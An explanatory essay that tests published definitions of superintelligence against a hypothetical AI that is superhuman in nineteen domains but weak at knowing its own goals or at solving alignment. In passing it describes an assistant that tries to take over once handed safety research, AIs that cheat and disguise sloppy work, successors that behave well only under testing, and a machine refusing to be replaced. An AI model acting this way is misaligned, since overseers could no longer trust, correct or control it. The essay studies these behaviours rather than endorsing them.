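# Whether an AI that is superhuman at most tasks but fails at one hard problem counts as superintelligent

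## The question and the terms it depends on

A superintelligence is an intellect far better than humans across cognitive tasks, meaning tasks of thought rather than physical work. AI researchers, companies and lawmakers all use the word, but they disagree about how many tasks a superintelligence has to cover and which humans it has to beat. This disagreement matters if the first candidate for superintelligence outdoes humanity at nearly everything but still does worse than some humans at one hard problem.

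Suppose that testers divide cognitive work into 20 domains and compare an AI system in each one with the best organised human group, whose performance they set at 1. The system scores 2 in 19 domains and 0.5 in the remaining one. The number 20 has some basis, since Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, count about ten to twenty top-level categories in the leading frameworks of human cognition. The scores are invented, and nobody has a good way to measure whether someone reasons "twice as well" as someone else. They illustrate a system that is far better than the best human group in almost every domain and clearly worse in one.

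### The two candidates for the weak domain

The weak domain will be either knowing one's own goals or solving alignment.

A system knows its own goals to the extent that it can predict what it will aim at and do, including in new situations. *Will misaligned AIs know that they're misaligned*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, defines an AI as "unknowingly misaligned" if it is less confident than its human overseers about its own future egregious behaviour and the goals behind it. Its example is an assistant that behaves well until researchers hand AI safety research over to it, and then tries to take over. The assistant might be unable to predict this before the handover, while its overseers might have discovered the tendency by deliberately provoking it in tests.

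A system can learn about its own states and goals from the inside, through introspection, or by studying records of its own conduct, as an outside auditor would. Poor introspection therefore makes a low score in this domain more likely but does not guarantee it.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its makers or users intend, and solving alignment means finding a method that does this reliably, even for very capable systems. Solving alignment is a research problem, and being good at it is different from being aligned. A system could have exactly the goals its makers intended, through luck or good training, and have no idea how to give them to a successor. It is also possible for a system to know how to align a successor without being aligned itself. Nobody has solved alignment yet. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes systems that often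 seem to be trying to make sloppy or incomplete work look good, and that commonly cheat on very difficult tasks without making the cheating clear.

Both profiles are coherent, which is enough for the example, though this doesn't make either one likely. One might expect a machine that beats humanity's best efforts at strategy and mathematics to also be good at understanding itself and at a technical problem like alignment. But according to the LessWrong essay, AIs that are bad at introspection and reflection can still be good at strategy, hacking and persuasion. The case for a weakness at alignment is more indirect. The lapses that Redwood Research describes occur mostly on tasks that are large or difficult, and on tasks whose results a program cannot easily check, and much alignment research fits that description.

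### Tasks and domains

A task is a single piece of work with a result that someone can judge, such as proving a given theorem. A domain is a class of related tasks that a definition or test counts as one item. People choose where one domain ends and another begins, and that choice affects whether a system counts as having a failure at all.

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, divide cognition into ten faculties, including memory, reasoning, problem solving and social cognition. Another is metacognition, which covers what a system knows about its own cognitive processes and how well it monitors and controls them. Knowing one's own goals would be at most part of that faculty. A system could do poorly at it but very well at the rest of metacognition, such as judging how reliable its own memory is, and still get a respectable metacognition score. Alignment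 has no faculty of its own either, and would presumably fall under problem solving, along with problems in subjects such as chemistry and tax law.

Morris and colleagues mention two much finer catalogues of working skills, one with 232 work activities and another with around 14,000 skills. The same underlying inability could sound like a serious gap when counted as one of ten faculties but like nothing when counted as one of 14,000 skills.

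A domain score also hides variation within the domain. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), an economic model of how people use AI, starts from the observation that a system can answer one question correctly and then give a confident wrong answer to a very similar one. This can happen even when the system's average accuracy is good. The 20-domain example leaves out this complication because its system is better than the human group at every task in the nineteen strong domains.

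### Which humans

The human reference group, the people testers compare the system with, scores 1. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) objects to the phrase "human-level AI" because it doesn't specify which humans or which capabilities. The usual choices of reference group are the median person, the best individual and the best organised group.

Even "the median person" needs a definition. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, while *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a well-educated adult. In *Position* (2023), which introduced the "Levels of AGI", Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill, so a test of English writing excludes anyone not fluent in English. This can raise the bar a great deal. On the violin, for example, a system is compared with the median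 violinist rather than the median adult, who cannot play. Their scale continues past the 90th and 99th percentiles to a top level at which, in the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary, the system outperforms 100% of humans, which means beating the best individual.

The best organised group is a still higher bar. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, defines this as the best that a large, well-coordinated group recruited from the whole human population could hypothetically achieve. Its example is tens of thousands of experts working on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. The technology is limited to that date because human ability grows with human tools. Without a cut-off, people could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and giving it the task.

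Their definition also counts whichever does better, the best individual or a group of the ideal size, because groups do not reliably beat their best member. *Collective intelligence in teams* explains that researchers call it weak synergy when a team does better than its average member and strong synergy when it does better than its best one. Strong synergy is hard to achieve. According to *Cognitive Distance, Absorptive Capacity and Group Rationality*, groups are often less rational than their most rational member. In 1999, for example, Garry Kasparov won a chess game over the internet against a team of more than 50,000 people, who chose each of their moves by vote.

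The same score can therefore rank very differently depending on the comparison. Suppose the median person would score 0.02 in the weak domain, a typical group of specialists 0.3 and the best individual 0.8. The system's score of 0.5 is then far above the median person's and higher than most groups would get, but below the scores of the best individual and the best organised group. A tester who compared the system with the median person would find no weak domain in this example.

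Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a competition at MIT in which eight teams of four or five strong mathematicians had four and a half hours to solve 23 very hard problems. OpenAI's o4-mini, a model long since overtaken, solved about 22% of the same problems. The average team solved 19%, and teams generally solved between 13% and 26%. Together, the eight teams solved about 35%, counting a problem as solved if at least one team solved it. So the model beat the average team but lost to the best one, and lost by more to the eight teams combined. Epoch AI points out that combining the teams favors the humans, because it gives them several attempts at a problem where the model had one. Whether the model was better than humans at these problems depends on which humans it is compared with and how they work together.

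### What failing at a problem can mean

"It fails at one problem" is also ambiguous. It could mean that some humans do better at the problem, that no human or machine has solved it, or that no intelligence could solve it. The AI is clearly weaker than humans at the problem only in the first case.

Mathematics has clear examples of problems nobody has solved. Epoch AI's *AI in math* lists a benchmark, announced in January 2026, of problems that professional mathematicians have seriously tried and failed to solve. A system that solves none of them has done no worse than those mathematicians. The standard example of an impossible problem is the halting problem, the task of deciding, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. No program can do this in all cases. Genewein and colleagues include it among the limits on any superintelligence, along with physical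 limits such as the speed of light. Holding such a failure against a machine would be odd, since no human could do better.

In the 20-domain example, the system's score of 0.5 is below the human score of 1, so some humans do better. If the domain is knowing one's own goals, this means the overseers predict the system's future conduct more accurately than the system does. Perfect self-prediction would be a different standard, and it may be impossible. The overseers may also be quite bad at knowing their own goals, so a test of whether the system understands itself as well as people understand themselves might give a different result.

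Alignment is harder to score. If only a complete solution counts, the human group scores zero, and a ratio to the human score makes no sense. Morris and colleagues face the same difficulty in designing a measure of uneven ability, and they warn that tasks humans cannot do at all may push a score to infinity. Scoring partial progress avoids this problem. A score of 0.5 then means that the system gets about half as far with alignment as the best human group does, for instance because it finds fewer workable methods or misses flaws that human researchers catch. Such a score shows a weakness relative to humans, which a failure to solve alignment completely would not, since humans have not solved it either.

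### AGI, superintelligence and jaggedness

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system roughly as capable as a human across most cognitive tasks. Burnell and colleagues trace the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud and to Shane Legg, who coined it independently in 2001 as a title for a book by Ben Goertzel. The book's description of AGI included a reasonable degree of self-understanding, so this criterion is about as old as the term.

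Superintelligence requires a higher level of ability than AGI. An AGI may be superhuman at some tasks, and Genewein and colleagues expect the first one to be superhuman at many, but it only has to match an ordinary person on most of the others. A superintelligence has to be far better across a wide range of tasks. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, doesn't qualify because it plays at a superhuman level but does nothing else. The system in the example has the breadth AlphaGo lacks, but fails at one hard problem.

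This kind of unevenness is called jaggedness. A system is jagged if it is far above humans at some tasks and below them at others. O'Toole (2026), in *Phrase*, traces the word to a 2023 working paper by Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, and to a July 2024 post in which Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, wrote about "jagged intelligence".

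No human is equally good at everything either, so Morris and colleagues compare a system with the average of many people. They call the system smooth if it is better or worse than that average by the same margin in every domain. The example system would be perfectly smooth if it scored 2 in all 20 domains, but its different score in one domain makes it jagged.

Most published examples of jaggedness involve tasks that nearly everyone finds easy. The Indian Express describes a software engineer who told several chatbots that he needed to take his car to a repair shop 50 metres away and asked whether to walk or drive. They told him to walk, a few months after AI from Google and OpenAI had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. By contrast, the weak domain in the 20-domain example is hard for humans too, and perhaps only the best of them are ahead of the AI.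 Falling behind the world's best alignment researchers doesn't make people doubt that a system is intelligent at all, as the mistake about the car does, but it leaves open whether the system counts as superintelligent.

### Three families of definition

Definitions of superintelligence treat such a gap in one of three ways. An all-domains definition excludes any system that humans outperform in even one domain, so the example system is not a superintelligence. A nearly-all-domains definition requires superiority in "virtually all" domains. The example system qualifies if one exception in twenty is few enough and the definition does not treat the weak domain as indispensable. An overall definition requires the AI to be better than humans on balance, so the result depends on how much weight the weak domain gets relative to the other nineteen.

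A domain's importance may not match its share of the list. The historian Thomas Hughes, who studied how electrical systems developed, used the term "reverse salient" for the one technical or social problem that holds a whole system back. One Useful Thing's *The Shape of AI* applies the term to AI, where a single weakness can keep strong abilities from being useful until somebody fixes it. Knowing one's own goals and solving alignment are both plausible reverse salients. How a system uses its skill in the other nineteen domains depends on its goals, and a system that scores 0.5 in either of these domains may be unable to foresee those goals or correct them.

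## What the published definitions say about a single failure

Most people who have defined superintelligence did not discuss a system with one weak domain, so whether such a system counts depends on their exact wording. The test case is the system from the 20-domain example. It scores 2 in nineteen domains and 0.5 in the last, where the best organised human group scores 1 and the best individual 0.8. The weak domain is either knowing its own goals or solving alignment, and under some definitions it matters which.

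### Definitions that require every domain

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". His next sentence shows that he meant the machine would beat every person at each activity separately, not just when its abilities are taken together. He reasons that the machine could design better machines because designing machines is one of the intellectual activities, and this only follows if the machine is ahead in every one.

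The example system is not ultraintelligent, because the best individual scores 0.8 in the weak domain and the system scores only 0.5. Good compares the machine with single people, though, so a loss to a team wouldn't count. If only a large laboratory could beat the system at alignment, the system would meet the definition, provided it was far ahead of the best individual researcher and not just slightly ahead.

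*Keep the Future Human* sets a stricter standard, requiring a superintelligence to far surpass human capabilities across all domains and outperform collective human expertise, so the example system does not qualify here either. The essay has a lower category, full AGI, for systems that can do roughly all human intellectual tasks on their own at expert level or better. The example system probably belongs there, since "roughly all" allows an exception.

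Under an all-domains definition, a machine becomes superintelligent only when it gains the last required ability. *Superintelligence Reading Group*, a set of discussion notes on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, makes a similar point about human-level AI. If "human-level" means at least as good as a human at every skill, the first human-level machine will be much better than a human at many of them. Likewise, a machine could be far beyond humanity in all but one domain for years before it met Good's definition, and it could have most of its effect on the world during those years.

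### Efficiency, and how one weak domain breaks it

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), also requires a superintelligence to be strongly superhuman or optimal in every cognitive domain. His reference entry *Superintelligent*, last updated in June 2016, grades performance in a domain as subhuman, par-human, weakly superhuman, strongly superhuman or optimal. A weakly superhuman machine is better than all humans most of the time and better than most humans all of the time. A strongly superhuman one is better than all humans by a significant margin, and nobody can beat an optimal one, as with perfect play at tic-tac-toe. The example system falls short because it isn't even weakly superhuman in its weak domain, where the best individual usually does better.

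Yudkowsky also expects a superintelligence to be "efficient" relative to every human and human group. This resembles economists' idea of an efficient market, in which nobody can reliably predict from public information that a share price will rise by 10% next month. Prices in such a market are often wrong, but nobody knows beforehand whether they are too high or too low.

Epistemic efficiency applies this to beliefs. A superintelligence may not know exactly how many hydrogen atoms the Sun contains, but no human should be able to predict that its estimate will be 10% too low. Any reasoning that led a human to expect such an error should also be available to the system, which would then correct its estimate. In symbols, if X is the true value and x̂ the system's estimate, the system is epistemically efficient relative to a person when

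E[x̂ − X | what the person knows] = 0,

which means that the person's best guess of the system's error is zero.

Instrumental efficiency is the same idea applied to plans. Let U measure how well an outcome satisfies the system's own preferences, and let π₀ be the plan it has chosen. The system is instrumentally efficient relative to humans if no human can find a plan π₁ for which

E[U | π₁] > E[U | π₀].

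Arbital's *Time-machine metaphor for efficient agents*, an article from an online reference work on AI alignment, illustrates this with a 2015 chess engine. When the engine makes a move that looks weak to a human, the sensible conclusion is that the human has missed something about that move or overrated the one they prefer. Companies don't meet this standard. Their share prices often rise when they dismiss a chief executive, because investors had already noticed a mistake the company kept making.

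An efficient system can still make errors, so long as humans cannot foresee them. But in a domain where humans do better than the system, they can foresee some of its errors. The assistant in the earlier example tries to seize control once it is in charge of safety research. Before the handover, it estimates the chance of this at 1%. Its overseers estimate 40%, and their estimates of such things are usually accurate. They expect the assistant's estimate to be 39 percentage points too low, so it is not epistemically efficient relative to them.

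The AI's mistaken prediction is a failure of epistemic efficiency whichever goals count as its own, but whether its plans are also inefficient depends on those goals. If it wants the safety research to succeed, working unsupervised is a bad plan by its own standards, and the overseers can suggest a better one that includes checks on its work. If the goal that counts is the hidden one of seizing control, working unsupervised serves that goal well.

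A weakness at alignment shows up when the system builds a successor. Suppose it wants the successor to share its goals, but chooses a training method that human researchers can see will make the successor behave well only during testing. If the researchers know a method without this flaw, their plan serves the system's preferences better than its own does, so the system is not instrumentally efficient. If it didn't care what its successor wanted, a careless choice of method would not be evidence of instrumental inefficiency. It would still be epistemically inefficient if researchers could predict which of its claims about training methods were wrong.

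Both comparisons are valid only if the humans and the system have the same evidence. An investor with inside information can predict a share price without showing that the market is inefficient. Similarly, if the overseers know about the assistant's tendency only from test results they withheld from it, the assistant may lack information rather than ability. They could check this by showing it the results and asking it to predict its conduct again. If its prediction is still worse than theirs, it lacks the ability.

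There is an argument that a superintelligence must be efficient at everything. Suppose it corrects any bias it knows about and is better than humans at predicting its own remaining errors. Then it can predict any error that humans can, and will already have corrected that error. The second assumption begs the question for the example system, which may be worse than humans at predicting its own errors. Because it is weak at alignment, it may also be worse at noticing where its alignment research goes wrong. The argument shows that a system with no such weakness is efficient, but not that a system far ahead of humans in other domains has no such weakness.

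A system that doesn't meet the strict definition of superintelligence can still be dangerous, and Yudkowsky doesn't claim otherwise. He expects most AI alignment problems to appear before full superintelligence, which he considers usually sufficient to cause them but rarely necessary. The strict definition is much more useful for reasoning about a machine that humans cannot outthink in any domain than for deciding when to start worrying.

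### "Practically every field" and "virtually all domains"

Bostrom's definitions allow exceptions. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), he defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". The fields he named were social skills, general wisdom and creativity in science. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes a more general, tentative definition from his 2014 book, which requires cognitive performance far beyond that of humans "in virtually all domains of interest".

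He gives no number for "practically every" or "virtually all", but in ordinary English nineteen out of twenty could reasonably count as either. His 1998 remarks on companies and the scientific community also support a lenient reading. He denies that they are superintelligences, partly because they are not intellects and partly because they do much worse than one human brain in many fields. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". The example system is an intellect, and it does worse than a human brain in only one field.

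The 1998 definition doesn't make clear which field a system can fail at and still qualify. If the three fields it names are only examples, a system could fail at one of them and still qualify, but if they are requirements, failing at general wisdom disqualifies it, however many other fields it masters. Bostrom doesn't define general wisdom, but people wouldn't normally call someone wise who had no idea what they would do once they had power. So it is doubtful whether a system that is poor at knowing its own goals counts as superintelligent under the 1998 definition.

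A weakness at alignment counts less against the example system under the 1998 wording. Alignment research needs scientific creativity, but so do physics and biology, where the system is far ahead of humans, so it could have more scientific creativity than any human and still do badly at one scientific problem.

By 2014 Bostrom had dropped the named fields from his definition and replaced "the best human brains" with "humans". He had also added the phrase "of interest", so failing at something nobody cares about doesn't disqualify a system. People do care about both of the example system's possible weaknesses, so it still has to qualify through "virtually all", and it probably does. Bostrom sets no limit on how bad the exception may be, so a score of 0.01 would count as one exception, the same as a score of 0.5.

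In a Gresham College lecture, Wilks (2019) quotes a still looser definition from Bostrom, which describes intellects that greatly outperform the best current human minds "across many very general cognitive domains". Wilks notes that Bostrom concedes this is vague, and explains that the definition requires many domains because computers have long beaten people in narrow ones, from arithmetic to chess. Nineteen domains are clearly "many", so an AI that greatly outperformed people in nineteen of twenty domains would meet this definition even if it had no ability in the last one.

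### Whether some tasks are compulsory

In the "Levels of AGI" scale, artificial superintelligence is a general system at the top level of performance, which means it outperforms every human. Morris and colleagues explain that a rating is the minimum performance a system reaches over most tasks, so a system can lose to humans at some tasks and still qualify. The example system meets this standard because it outperforms every human in nineteen of twenty domains.

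They are stricter when they discuss how a test would work. They expect that a system would have to pass a very high share of tasks, but probably not 100%, because humans are also uneven and still count as generally intelligent. They don't commit to a figure. They add that after enough testing, any undiscovered failures will be too specialised or unusual to matter in practice. This is plausible for small gaps, but it gives no reason to ignore a known failure in something as important as alignment.

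According to Morris and colleagues, testers can also show that a system falls short of a level by finding tasks that people can typically do but the system cannot adequately perform. People cannot typically do alignment research, so a weakness there would not disqualify the system under this rule. But most people can roughly describe what they want and what they would do in a familiar situation, so a system that couldn't might be disqualified. The example system could well manage this, and do worse than its overseers only at predicting its own behavior in unfamiliar situations.

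Morris and colleagues treat metacognitive abilities, such as learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help, as prerequisites for generality. Knowing when to ask for help requires a system to know the limits of its abilities and to judge how well it will do, or has done, at a task. They leave open whether a system must always perform metacognitive tasks to reach certain levels. If it must, failing one of these tasks could keep it from those levels, however well it does at other tasks.

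Their examples mostly concern what a system can do. A system might know exactly which theorems it can prove and still be wrong about what it would do with unsupervised access to a laboratory. It is unclear whether that error counts as a metacognitive failure under their framework. The error affects whether the system knows when to ask for help, since a system that doesn't foresee its own harmful conduct has no reason to ask anyone to guard against it. So the example system probably counts as superintelligent under the framework if it is weak at alignment, but the framework probably doesn't settle the question if the system is weak at knowing its own goals.

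### MIRI's two grades

MIRI uses separate terms for a system with a few weaknesses and a system with none that matter. *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (2025) explains both terms in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. The first term, "superhuman", describes an AI that has whatever general ability separates humans from chimpanzees and is clearly better overall than the smartest individual humans at solving problems and working out what is true. Top humans may still do better at a few tasks. The example system easily meets this definition because it concerns overall ability.

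A "superintelligent" AI has to be so far ahead that individual humans and real-world groups of humans cannot compete with it at all in any practically important domain. It can therefore have a weak domain only if that domain has no practical importance. If the example system were weak only at composing limericks, it would probably be superintelligent. Knowing its own goals and solving alignment both matter a great deal to anyone deciding whether to hand power to such a system, so if it is weak at either, it is superhuman but not superintelligent. A slight lead over humans in the weak domain would not be enough, because humans could still compete there.

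MIRI's standard is easier to meet in one respect because it refers to real-world groups. If a perfectly organised humanity could beat a system at alignment, but no existing group or person came close, MIRI would not count that as a weakness. This does not help the example system, because an individual already beats it.

The book mostly uses the two words interchangeably. The difference matters in its second part, which describes AIs that start out only slightly smarter than humans and later take over. *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* adds that an AI doesn't need to be superintelligent to cause human extinction. So in MIRI's view, being merely superhuman doesn't make the example system safe.

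### DeepMind's bar and the alternative it rejected

In Google DeepMind's *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein and colleagues define artificial superintelligence as a general system that exceeds large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. This definition allows some exceptions, but the human groups it uses for comparison are very strong. Each has tens of thousands of experts, about as many as a whole specialised research field or a large corporation, who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology and knowledge of 2010. A group of 20,000 would put 200,000 person-years into the problem. The system should also be at least about ten times as fast as the group, so it would have a year or less.

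Because the rule is "virtually all", the example system may pass despite its weak domain, provided it also meets the speed requirement. Its nineteen scores of 2 mean that it is far ahead of the best human group in almost every domain. As with Bostrom's definition, passing depends on whether nineteen domains out of twenty count as "virtually all".

If the domain is alignment, the 2010 cut-off might mean that the example system has no weak domain by DeepMind's standard. Much of today's alignment research consists of experiments on large language models, which nobody had in 2010. A group with 2010 technology would have to do much of its work on paper, at least at first. The system could therefore do worse than today's alignment researchers and still outperform that group.

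Genewein and colleagues also considered another definition, "human obsolescence", under which a system would be superintelligent if it performed virtually identically with and without the help of a large group of humans. The example system fails this test in its weak domain, because it scores 0.5 there on its own and humans who take over the work raise the score to at least 1. They might score even higher by using the system as an assistant.

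This verdict depends on looking at the weak domain separately. Genewein and colleagues would compare general intelligence scores, and in a plain average over the 20 domains, human help raises the score only from 1.925 to 1.95, which someone could call virtually identical. But humans are hardly obsolete if they can double the system's score on a problem that matters.

The alternative test is in one way even stricter than the all-domains definitions, because humans can be worse than a system at everything and still be useful to it. Suppose the system finds 90 of the 100 flaws in a design. A human team finds only 60, but five of them are among the ten that the system missed. The system is better, but together they find 95. The test is also less strict about problems that neither the system nor humans can solve, because adding humans doesn't help with those.

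Genewein and colleagues rejected the alternative because it sets a higher bar, perhaps much higher if humans can use AI to extend their own abilities. They also thought it could wrongly suggest that humans would be unnecessary. Even if humans could add nothing to the system's cognitive work, they would still be needed to use the system to produce something they find worthwhile.

They seem to care more about breadth than a perfect record. They write that a system at human-expert level across a broad set of tasks, but not above it, would arguably also be a form of superintelligence, somewhere between AGI and their main definition. Such a system could lose to the best human group in all 20 domains, so it would be strange to call it superintelligent even in a qualified sense but deny the label to a system that loses in only one.

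### Good's argument depends on one ability

Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, because it would far surpass people at all intellectual activities, and designing machines is one of them. Those machines could design better ones again, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

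The first step is fairly secure, because a machine that is a better designer than the people who designed it should be able to improve on their design. But the explosion continues only if each new machine can design the next, which the definition does not guarantee.

Good's argument depends only on the machine's ability to design machines. He needed it to surpass people at all intellectual activities only because this guarantees that it surpasses them at design. The argument would still work if the example system's weak domain were poetry, but it would fail at the first step if that domain were machine design, even though Bostrom's 2014 definition would probably still count the system as superintelligent. A system ahead of humans only at machine design might set off an intelligence explosion without meeting any of the definitions. Such a narrow system may not be possible, since designing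 machines draws on many other abilities. Good expected that the machine would need great skill with ordinary language, so that its instructor could teach it quickly and it could later teach the instructor.

A system that is poor at knowing its own goals could presumably still design a more capable machine. A weakness at alignment would hinder it only if a "better" machine means one that does what its designer wants more effectively, rather than simply a more capable one. Alignment is then part of the design work, and the example system is bad at part of the one activity that Good's argument depends on.

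Good's condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control" concerns its willingness to help. He could take the ability for granted, because a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity must also be better at working out how to control machines. A system that is weak at alignment could be entirely willing to help and still give bad advice, and one that is weak at knowing its own goals might sincerely but wrongly report that it was docile.

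Good also mentions a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job. He didn't think this was a serious obstacle, since the machine could gradually improve itself by acquiring new equipment. Good (1962) had already suggested that a selfish machine could, for example, become larger instead of designing its replacement. A system that cannot solve alignment has a better reason to refuse, because it can't ensure that its successor will share its goals. Improving itself might not avoid the problem, since its goals could change in the process.

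If an intelligence explosion does happen, the weakness may not last. A successor could be better than humans at knowing its own goals or at alignment, and would then count as superintelligent even under a strict definition. But humans would have had to rely on the earlier system while it had the weakness.

### The verdicts side by side

All verdicts are based on the scores given at the start of the section. Each verdict applies to both possible weaknesses except where the table shows a difference.

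| Definition | Reference group | Exceptions allowed | Verdict on the example system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | Any individual, however clever | None | Not ultraintelligent |
| Bostrom, 1998 | The best individuals | A few, though perhaps not in the three named fields | Probably superintelligent if weak at alignment; doubtful if weak at knowing its own goals |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Humans, not further specified | A few, plus any domain of no interest | Probably superintelligent |
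| Yudkowsky, 2016 | Every individual and every group | None, apart from tasks where nobody can do better | Not superintelligent |
| Morris and colleagues, 2023 | Every individual | Probably a small share of tasks; metacognitive tasks may be compulsory | Probably superintelligent if weak at alignment; undecided if weak at knowing its own goals |
| *Keep the Future Human* | Collective human expertise | None | Not superintelligent; probably full AGI |
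| MIRI's "superhuman", 2025 | The smartest individuals | A few tasks | Superhuman |
| MIRI's "superintelligent", 2025 | Individuals and real-world groups | Only domains of no practical importance | Not superintelligent |
| Genewein and colleagues, adopted definition, 2026 | Tens of thousands of coordinated experts, ten years, 2010 technology, one problem | A few ("virtually all" tasks) | May be superintelligent |
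| Genewein and colleagues, rejected alternative, 2026 | The same system with a large group of humans helping it | None that humans can noticeably improve | Not superintelligent, unless an average hides the gap |

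## How a single failure changes an overall score

Anyone who calls an AI better than humans on balance has to combine its results from many domains into one verdict. Several reasonable ways of doing this give different weight to a single failure.

### Four ways to score the same system

The example system scores 2 in nineteen domains and 0.5 in the twentieth, and the best organised human group scores 1 in every domain. The arithmetic mean adds up the scores and divides by their number:

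(19 × 2 + 0.5) / 20 = 1.925.

Without the weakness the mean would be 2, so the failure lowers it by 0.075. Even a score of zero in the weak domain would leave the mean at 1.9, nearly twice the human score.

The geometric mean multiplies the 20 scores and takes the twentieth root:

(2¹⁹ × 0.5)^(1/20) = 2^0.9 ≈ 1.87.

The geometric mean suits ratios better than the arithmetic mean. Suppose there were only two domains, and testers set human performance at 1 in each. A system that scored 2 in one and 0.5 in the other would have an arithmetic mean of 1.25, ahead of the humans. But if testers set the system's performance at 1 instead, the humans would score 0.5 and 2, and their mean of 1.25 would put them ahead. The geometric mean is 1 in both cases, so the system and the humans tie.

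The geometric mean is also more sensitive to very low scores. If the system's score in the weak domain fell from 0.5 to 0.01, its geometric mean would drop from 1.87 to 1.53. A score of zero would make the mean zero, because the scores are multiplied together. But a nonzero score would have to fall below 2⁻¹⁹, or about 0.000002, before the mean dropped below the human score of 1. Someone who chooses this rule to penalize uneven systems will therefore get only a mild penalty for almost any weakness, unless the score is exactly zero.

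The other two rules use the minimum score and the share of domains won. The minimum is the system's worst score, 0.5. An all-domains definition in effect requires the minimum to be above the human score, since a system that is ahead in its worst domain is ahead in all of them. The share of domains won is 19 out of 20, or 95%. This rule comes closest to the wording "virtually all", but it ignores the size of wins and losses, so narrowly missing the human score lowers the share as much as scoring zero.

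Weights make less difference than one might expect. Suppose the weak domain, alignment, gets a share w of the total weight and the other nineteen domains divide the rest. The arithmetic mean is then 2 − 1.5w, which falls to the human level only when w reaches two thirds. The geometric mean is 2^(1 − 2w), which falls to the human level when w is one half, so it puts the human group ahead only if alignment counts for more than the other nineteen domains combined. The minimum puts the human group ahead whatever the weights are. So people who disagree about whether the system is ahead of humans probably disagree about whether strengths can make up for a weakness at all, rather than about the exact weights.

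### Dividing the domains differently

All four results depend on how testers divide tasks into domains. Suppose a second group of testers splits the weak domain into five. If that domain is alignment, the five might be choosing a goal, training a system to pursue it, testing for hidden goals, monitoring the system in use and controlling its successors. The same system scores 0.5 in each. It now wins 19 domains out of 24, or 79%, and its arithmetic mean is (19 × 2 + 5 × 0.5) / 24, or about 1.69.

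A third group thinks alignment is just one kind of problem solving and merges it with four of the strong domains. The merged domain gets the average of its five parts, (4 × 2 + 0.5) / 5 = 1.7. There are now 16 domains, and the system wins all of them.

| Rule | 20 domains | Weak domain split into five | Weak domain merged with four others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 1.925 | 1.69 | 1.98 |
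| Geometric mean | 1.87 | 1.50 | 1.98 |
| Minimum | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| Share of domains won | 95% | 79% | 100% |

The minimum looks like the strictest of the four rules, but even it doesn't reflect the weakness at all when it is taken over the merged list. A system can pass an all-domains definition because the testers chose broad domains. Burnell and colleagues' ten faculties, which don't include alignment as a separate item, could easily have this effect.

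Splitting a problem into parts can also expose worse failures. A score of 0.5 for alignment as a whole might be the average of 1.1, 0.7, 0.4, 0.3 and 0 on its five parts. If testers scored the parts separately, the 1.1 would give the system one more win, but the 0 would make its geometric mean zero.

The obvious repair is to give each of the five new domains a fifth of the old one's weight. If the system scores 0.5 in all five, both means and the weighted share of wins return to their earlier values. But this only works if everyone already agrees that the original domain deserved a twentieth of the total weight. The number 20 is only a rough count of categories and doesn't measure how much alignment matters.

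### Averaging over every possible environment

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, tried to avoid a hand-picked list of domains by including every task that a computer could set. They informally define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment returns an observation and a numerical reward after each action. In one example, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if it is right. Always guessing one is the best policy if the coins are fair, but if they are heavily biased, an intelligent agent eventually notices and changes its guess.

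The intelligence of an agent π is then

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all computable environments μ. V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each additional bit of program halves it, so simple environments count for much more than complex ones. Legg and Hutter chose these weights to reward agents that follow Occam's razor and prefer the simplest explanation that fits what they have seen.

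They also require that no environment pays out more than 1 in total, which limits what one failure can cost. Take two agents, π and π′, that do equally well everywhere except in a single environment ν. All the other terms cancel, and the difference between their scores is

Υ(π) − Υ(π′) = 2^(−K(ν)) × [V(π, ν) − V(π′, ν)].

Both rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the overall scores can differ by at most 2^(−K(ν)), the weight of that environment. A complete failure lowers the score by at most about 0.001 if the environment's shortest description takes 10 bits, and by at most about 8 × 10⁻³¹ if it takes 100 bits. Without the limit on rewards, one environment with an enormous reward could outweigh all the others.

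A single success affects the overall score as little as a single failure does. Legg and Hutter discuss IBM's chess computer, Deep Blue, which is the opposite of the example system. It excels in one domain and is useless in the rest, so its score is very low. They argue that even a crude agent that only keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards would score higher, because it can exploit simple patterns in many environments.

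A small drop in the score doesn't show that a failure is unimportant, though. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) criticises the measure for its bias towards simple environments. Almost all environments need more than 100 bits to describe, but the ones that need 100 or fewer determine nearly the whole score. An agent could therefore fail in almost every environment and lose almost none of its score.

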